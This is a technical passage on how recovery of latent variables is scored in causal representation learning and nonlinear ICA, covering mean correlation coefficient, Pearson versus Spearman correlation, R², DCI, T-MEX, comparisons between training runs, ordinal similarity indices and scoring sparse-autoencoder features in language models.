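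Linearity combines two claims. The first is that an observation moves along a straight line when one latent changes. Applying an invertible map to each latent doesn't change the shape of that path, so once the latents are separated, the data can support or refute this claim. The second is that equal steps in the latent move the observation by equal distances. We stipulate this, which amounts to measuring the latent by D_i. For a linear decoder, D_i is |b − a| times the length of the i-th column. A mercury thermometer with evenly spaced marks relies on a similar convention, that equal expansions of the mercury stand for equal steps in temperature. Song and colleagues cite evidence that linear approximations capture much of the variation in activations in particular contexts, which bears on the first claim but not the second.

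We can test the spacing if we have one more anchor than we need to fix it. Suppose a theorem implies that the true size is az + b, where z is the learned latent, and anchors of 10 and 20 cm have the learned values 3 and 7. A third photograph with the learned value 4 should then show a ball of 12.5 cm. If the ball measures 15 cm, the order is still right, but at least one of the theorem's assumptions is false.

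## How agreement up to an elementwise map is measured

Researchers who propose a method for recovering latents usually test it on data they generated themselves. They know the true latents of every input, so they can compare them directly with the learned ones. Most summarise the comparison by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes three steps:

1. Correlate every true latent with every learned latent over a set of test inputs, and drop the signs.
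2. Match each true latent to a different learned latent so that the matched correlations have the largest possible sum.
3. Average the matched correlations.

Suppose the first learned latent has absolute correlations of 0.2 with Z_1 and 0.9 with Z_2, and the second has 0.8 and 0.3. The best matching pairs the first with Z_2 and the second with Z_1, so the MCC is the average of 0.9 and 0.8, which is 0.85. Reversing or renumbering the learned latents doesn't change the MCC, because it uses absolute correlations and the best matching.

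Some papers leave out the one-to-one matching. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) scores each learned latent by its highest correlation with any true latent. A model that learned Z_1 twice and nothing about an independent Z_2 would then score 1, instead of the 0.5 it would get with one-to-one matching.

### Pearson or Spearman

Many papers use Pearson's linear correlation in the first step. Let Z be standard normal, and suppose a model learns exp(sZ). The covariance of the two is s·exp(s²/2), and the variance of exp(sZ) is exp(s²)·(exp(s²) − 1), so their correlation is

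s / √(exp(s²) − 1).

If a latent z is standard normal and the model recovers exp(sz), the Pearson correlation between the two is 0.76, 0.27 and 0.03 for s = 1, 2 and 3. Spearman's rho is 1 in all three cases, because the model has recovered the latent up to an increasing function each time, which is all most theorems guarantee.

*Finite-Sample Analysis* uses Pearson correlation and defines the identification error as 1 − MCC, so exp(3Z) would have an error of 0.97. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) found the same fault in SAP, an older score that relies on linear regression. When the true latents were spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the learned latents were their 15th powers, SAP was 0.32.

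Lachapelle and colleagues chose Spearman correlation because their theorem allows the recovered latents to differ from the true ones by nonlinear elementwise maps. Pearson correlation is the right choice when a theorem determines the latents except for their order and scale, as the one in *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) does for linear decoders.

A Spearman score below 1 is hard to interpret directly. If a true and a learned latent are jointly Gaussian after suitable increasing maps, a rho of 0.95 means that the two latents order about 10% of pairs of inputs differently. At 0.71, roughly what Cliff scored on the images of two balls, the share is about 24%. Kendall's tau gives this share as (1 − τ)/2 without any assumption about the distribution, provided the learned latent isn't reversed. Because MCC is an average over latents, a score of 0.9 over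 ten latents may also mean that the model recovered nine perfectly and the tenth not at all.

Spearman correlation can also be too low. If a latent has four equally common levels, and a model relabels 1, 2, 3, 4 as 2, 4, 1, 3, rho is 0 although we can still tell exactly which inputs share a level. The same can happen when a continuous latent's range has gaps, because a model may swap the pieces that the gaps separate. A low score is a failure only if the theorem guarantees a monotone function.

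### When the true latents are correlated

Spearman can also be too high. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, give an example with three true latents of variance 1, where Z_2 and Z_3 have correlation ρ and Z_1 is uncorrelated with both. The model learns Z_1 correctly but mixes the other two:

Ẑ_2 = Z_2 + εZ_3 and Ẑ_3 = εZ_2 + Z_3.

The covariance of Z_2 and Ẑ_2 is 1 + ερ, and the variance of Ẑ_2 is 1 + ε² + 2ερ. The same holds for Z_3 and Ẑ_3, so for ε between 0 and 1 the Pearson MCC is

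⅓·(1 + 2(1 + ερ)/√(1 + ε² + 2ερ)).

| Correlation of Z_2 and Z_3 | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC for ε = 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| MCC for ε = 1 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Across each row, the mixing stays the same and only the correlation changes. In the second row, both learned latents equal Z_2 + Z_3, so nothing computed from them can separate the two true latents. The score still reaches 0.98 when the true latents are highly correlated, because both then resemble their sum. If the latents are jointly Gaussian, Spearman correlation gives similar numbers.

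If the population Spearman MCC is exactly 1 and the latents are continuous, each learned latent is a monotone function of its partner. Real scores are slightly below 1, however, and a score of 0.98 may come from a little noise or from complete mixing. We should therefore report the correlations among the true latents next to the MCC.

### A classification of failures

Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA from 2020 to 2025 and found that 25 relied on MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI. R² is the share of the true latents' variance that a regression on all the learned latents explains. For DCI, researchers train a predictor of each true latent and record how much it uses each learned latent. DCI's disentanglement score is 1 if each learned latent helps predict only one true latent.

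Joshi and colleagues argue that each score works only under certain assumptions, which they sort into those about the true latents and those about the encoder. The latents may be independent, correlated or tied together by exact equations. In an electrical circuit, for example, temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current together determine voltage, so only two of these four latents can vary freely. The encoder may transform each latent separately, mix several, leave some out, spread one over several coordinates or output random numbers.

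The tests of the scores used encoders defined by formulas, so training errors couldn't affect the results. Most tests used 1,000 inputs, five or ten true latents and five random repetitions.

- **Correlated latents.** For an encoder that mixes latents linearly, MCC rose to as much as 0.97 as the correlation increased. DCI disentanglement was near 0 even for moderate mixing, so it hardly distinguished a mixing encoder from a useless one.
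- **Missing latents.** MCC was 1 even when the encoder kept only one of ten independent latents, because it averages over matched pairs only. R² fell in proportion to the number of latents kept. When the missing latent was the cube of one that the encoder kept, R² correctly stayed near 1. No score recognised that a missing latent was redundant if it depended on two others jointly.
- **Extra coordinates.** When the encoder spread each latent over several coordinates, such as its sine and cosine, Pearson MCC fell from about 0.85 with two coordinates per latent to 0.65 with ten, though no information was lost. For linear mixing, DCI disentanglement rose from 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of coordinates per latent grew from 1.5 to ten.
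- **Random output.** With half as many random coordinates as inputs, Pearson MCC was 0.83. R² stayed near 0.

The last failure comes from choosing the best match among many. With n inputs, the correlation between two unrelated variables is typically about 1/√n in size, and the largest of m such correlations is about √(2·ln(m)/n). Joshi and colleagues conclude that MCC is unreliable when m/n exceeds about 0.1. We don't think this threshold follows from their formula, which depends on m only through its logarithm. With 4,096 coordinates and 8,192 inputs, m/n is 0.5, but the formula gives a largest correlation of only 0.05. The formula also gives 0.48 where they observed 0.83, so computing the score for a random encoder of the same size, as they also advise, is safer.

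They recommend R² for correlated latents because correlation doesn't inflate it. But R² avoids that problem by measuring whether the encoder kept the information, not whether it separated the latents. If a regression can use all the learned latents at once, it can undo any linear mixing and reach an R² of 1.

### What regression scores can and can't detect

Linear regression has the same weakness as Pearson correlation, so a test of elementwise recovery needs a more flexible regression, such as a regression tree or a neural network. Given enough data, such a regression makes the same predictions from h(Z) as from Z for any invertible h, including maps that swap pieces or relabel levels. But if it uses all the learned latents, its predictions are also unaffected by maps that mix them. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) reports a regression-based score of 1.00 for the information kept, both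 for a rotated encoder and for one that entangled the latents in another way. Their DCI disentanglement scores were 0.40 and 0.28, respectively.

*Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) therefore uses MCC to test whether single latents are recovered, and R² to test whether a group of latents whose members may remain mixed is recovered.

We can detect mixing with a regression by predicting each true latent from one learned latent at a time. *Benchmarks, Algorithms, and Metrics for Hierarchical Disentanglement* (2021) proposes such a score and requires a high R² in the opposite direction too. Both directions matter because a function may lose information. For example, if the model learns the absolute value of a standard normal Z, we can predict the learned latent perfectly from the true one, but the R² for predicting Z from its absolute value is 0.

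Dependence between the true latents can also make R² misleading. Suppose Z_2 = Z_1 + e, where Z_1 has variance 1 and the independent noise e has variance 0.25. A model that recovers Z_1 perfectly, and nothing else, then predicts Z_2 with an R² of 0.8. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that R² measures how well we can predict a latent, not whether a model has identified it.

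### Learned latents as measurements

Yao and colleagues treat a learned latent as a measuring instrument. A measurement model specifies which true latents each learned latent should respond to, based on an identifiability theorem or on what the user needs. For elementwise recovery, each learned latent should respond to one true latent.

The T-MEX score uses conditional independence tests to check whether the learned latents fit the measurement model. For every learned latent Ẑ_j and true latent Z_i, we test whether Ẑ_j is independent of Z_i given all the other true latents. Dependence means that Ẑ_j responds to Z_i itself, not just to something correlated with it. T-MEX is the number of tests whose results disagree with the measurement model, so a perfect score is 0. In the example Z_2 = Z_1 + e, a learned latent that contains only Z_1 passes because it is independent of Z_2 given Z_1.

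Even a correct model may not score exactly 0. If the tests have a 5% false alarm rate and always detect a real dependence, and the measurement model contains two independences, the expected score is at most 0.1.

Yao and colleagues tried this on a simulated problem in which one latent, Z_1, confounds a treatment and its outcome. They compared a well-trained encoder, a poorly trained one, and a copy of the well-trained encoder with Z_2 and Z_3 mixed into its output. The table gives averages over 50 datasets of 4,096 observations each.

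| Encoder | T-MEX | R² for Z_1 | R² for Z_2 | R² for Z_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.752 | 0.800 |
| Poorly trained | 1.18 | 0.667 | 0.831 | 0.871 |
| Mixed on purpose | 2.00 | 0.939 | 0.542 | 0.663 |

T-MEX detects both unwanted latents in the deliberately mixed encoder, even though its R² for Z_1 is high, at 0.939. Models with a higher T-MEX also gave more biased estimates of the treatment effect.

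In a second test, 2,400 models classified whether ants in videos were grooming, so that researchers could estimate the effect of exposing the ants to a pathogen. Among models that were more than 80% accurate, those with a T-MEX score of 1 gave significantly more biased effect estimates than those with a score of 0 (p = 0.0047). The statistical test treats the models as independent although they were evaluated on the same experiment, so we put less weight on the p-value than on the direction of the result.

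Elementwise maps preserve conditional independence, so if the tests make no errors, all equivalent models get the same T-MEX score once we have matched their latents. But T-MEX doesn't measure whether a learned latent keeps all the information about the true latent it is matched to. It also penalizes a learned latent that contains a trace of a second true latent as much as one that mixes the two equally, provided the sample is large enough to detect the trace.

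The next table compares the scores for three models of two independent standard normal latents, Z_1 and Z_2, assuming unlimited data and perfect tests. The first model learns exp(3Z_1) and exp(3Z_2), the second learns the pair rotated by 45 degrees, and the third learns |Z_1| and |Z_2|.

| Score | Exponentials | Rotation | Absolute values | What a perfect score establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
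| Pearson MCC | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0 | Each latent is az + b, so we can compare gaps |
| Spearman MCC | 1 | 0.69 | 0 | Each latent is monotone, so we can compare order |
| Flexible R², all latents together | 1 | 1 | 0 | The model kept all the information, perhaps mixed |
| Flexible R², single latents in both directions | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | We can tell which inputs share a value |
| T-MEX (0 is best) | 0 | 2 | 0 | No mixing, but information may be missing |

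For elementwise recovery with continuous latents, we would report the Spearman or Kendall correlation for each matched pair, together with T-MEX. The rank correlation detects lost information, and T-MEX detects mixing that correlated latents might hide.

### Comparing two trained models

We can't compute any of these scores for a model of real photographs whose true latents nobody knows. But we can train the model twice from different random starting points and compare the runs:

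1. Pass the same new photographs through both encoders.
2. Compute Spearman's rho between each latent of the first model and each latent of the second, and match them as for MCC.
3. Plot each matched pair, with one point for each photograph.

If both models recovered the same latent up to a monotone function, the points lie on a single rising or falling curve, whose exact shape doesn't matter. The curve falls for the earlier pair of runs, which learned Z_1³ and −exp(Z_1). A curve that breaks into pieces, some rising and some falling, suggests gaps in the range of values the latent takes.

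If the points form a cloud, we can look at photographs for which the first model's latent falls in a narrow band. If the second model's latent still depends on the first model's other latents within that band, at least one of the models mixes latents. If the remaining scatter is unrelated to the other latents, the cause is more likely to be noise or incomplete training.

A clean curve shows that the runs agree, but two runs can agree on the same wrong solution. Two Darmois constructions always do this if they use the observed variables in the same order. Varying the architecture as well as the random starting point therefore helps. Agreement on geodesic distances is weaker evidence, because it doesn't rule out mixing.

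### Ordinal similarity between representations

Another way to compare two models is to check whether they agree on which inputs are similar. In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) draw three inputs, A, B and C, at random and check in each model whether A is closer to B than to C. The Triplet Similarity Index (TSI) is the share of triplets on which the models agree. The Quadruplet Similarity Index (QSI) instead uses four inputs and checks whether A is closer to B than C is to D.

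Both indices are 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.5 for unrelated representations, regardless of the number of inputs or dimensions. They also take little computation to estimate, and about 18,400 random triplets are enough to estimate the TSI to within 0.01 with 95% probability. When Soares and colleagues trained image classifiers from different random seeds, the networks became more similar during training but never reached the agreement of a network with itself.

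Despite the name, these indices don't test recovery up to an elementwise map, because they compare the order of distances, not the order of values. Soares and colleagues give an example with four inputs on a line at 0, 1, D and D + 2, where D is large. Moving the last one to D + 1 keeps the inputs in the same order, so an increasing map could make this change, but the QSI drops to 1/3. Rotations mix latents but leave both indices unchanged.

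We could fix the first problem by converting every latent to its quantile before measuring distances. Equivalent models whose latents are related by monotone maps would then give the same Euclidean distances between inputs, because reversing or renumbering the latents doesn't change those distances.

### Scoring features in language models

Mueller and colleagues measured how well the features of sparse autoencoders recover the known concepts in 1,007 test sentences. They correlated each value of a concept, such as "positive sentiment", with every feature and kept the highest correlation. They then averaged these correlations over the values of each concept, and averaged the results over concepts.

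Supervised classifiers scored higher than the autoencoders unless two concepts were almost perfectly correlated in the training data. One type of autoencoder, which learns from differences between pairs of texts, kept a steady score even when two concepts always occurred together in training.

Mueller and colleagues also used DCI-ES, an extension of DCI that measures disentanglement, completeness, informativeness and explicitness. Completeness is high if a single feature represents each concept. Informativeness measures whether we can predict a concept from all the features, and explicitness whether a simple predictor is enough. According to Mueller and colleagues, perfect informativeness and explicitness imply recovery up to an invertible linear map, while perfect disentanglement, completeness and informativeness imply recovery up to an elementwise map. The autoencoders scored high on everything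 except completeness, so the results support recovery up to a linear map but not up to an elementwise one. As we saw, steering a single feature still changed unintended concepts, which these scores didn't predict.

Choosing the best of many features makes the chance matches that Joshi and colleagues describe more likely. With 1,007 sentences and 16,000 random features, their formula gives a highest correlation of about 0.14. Mueller and colleagues included an untrained autoencoder as a baseline, which is a good check for this.

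A linear correlation with a yes-or-no label also depends on the feature's scale. Suppose a feature has the values 1, 1, 1 and 9 in four sentences with positive sentiment and 0 in each of four sentences without it. It separates the two groups perfectly, but its correlation with the label is only 0.52. The area under the ROC curve is 1 and stays 1 under every increasing map of the feature.
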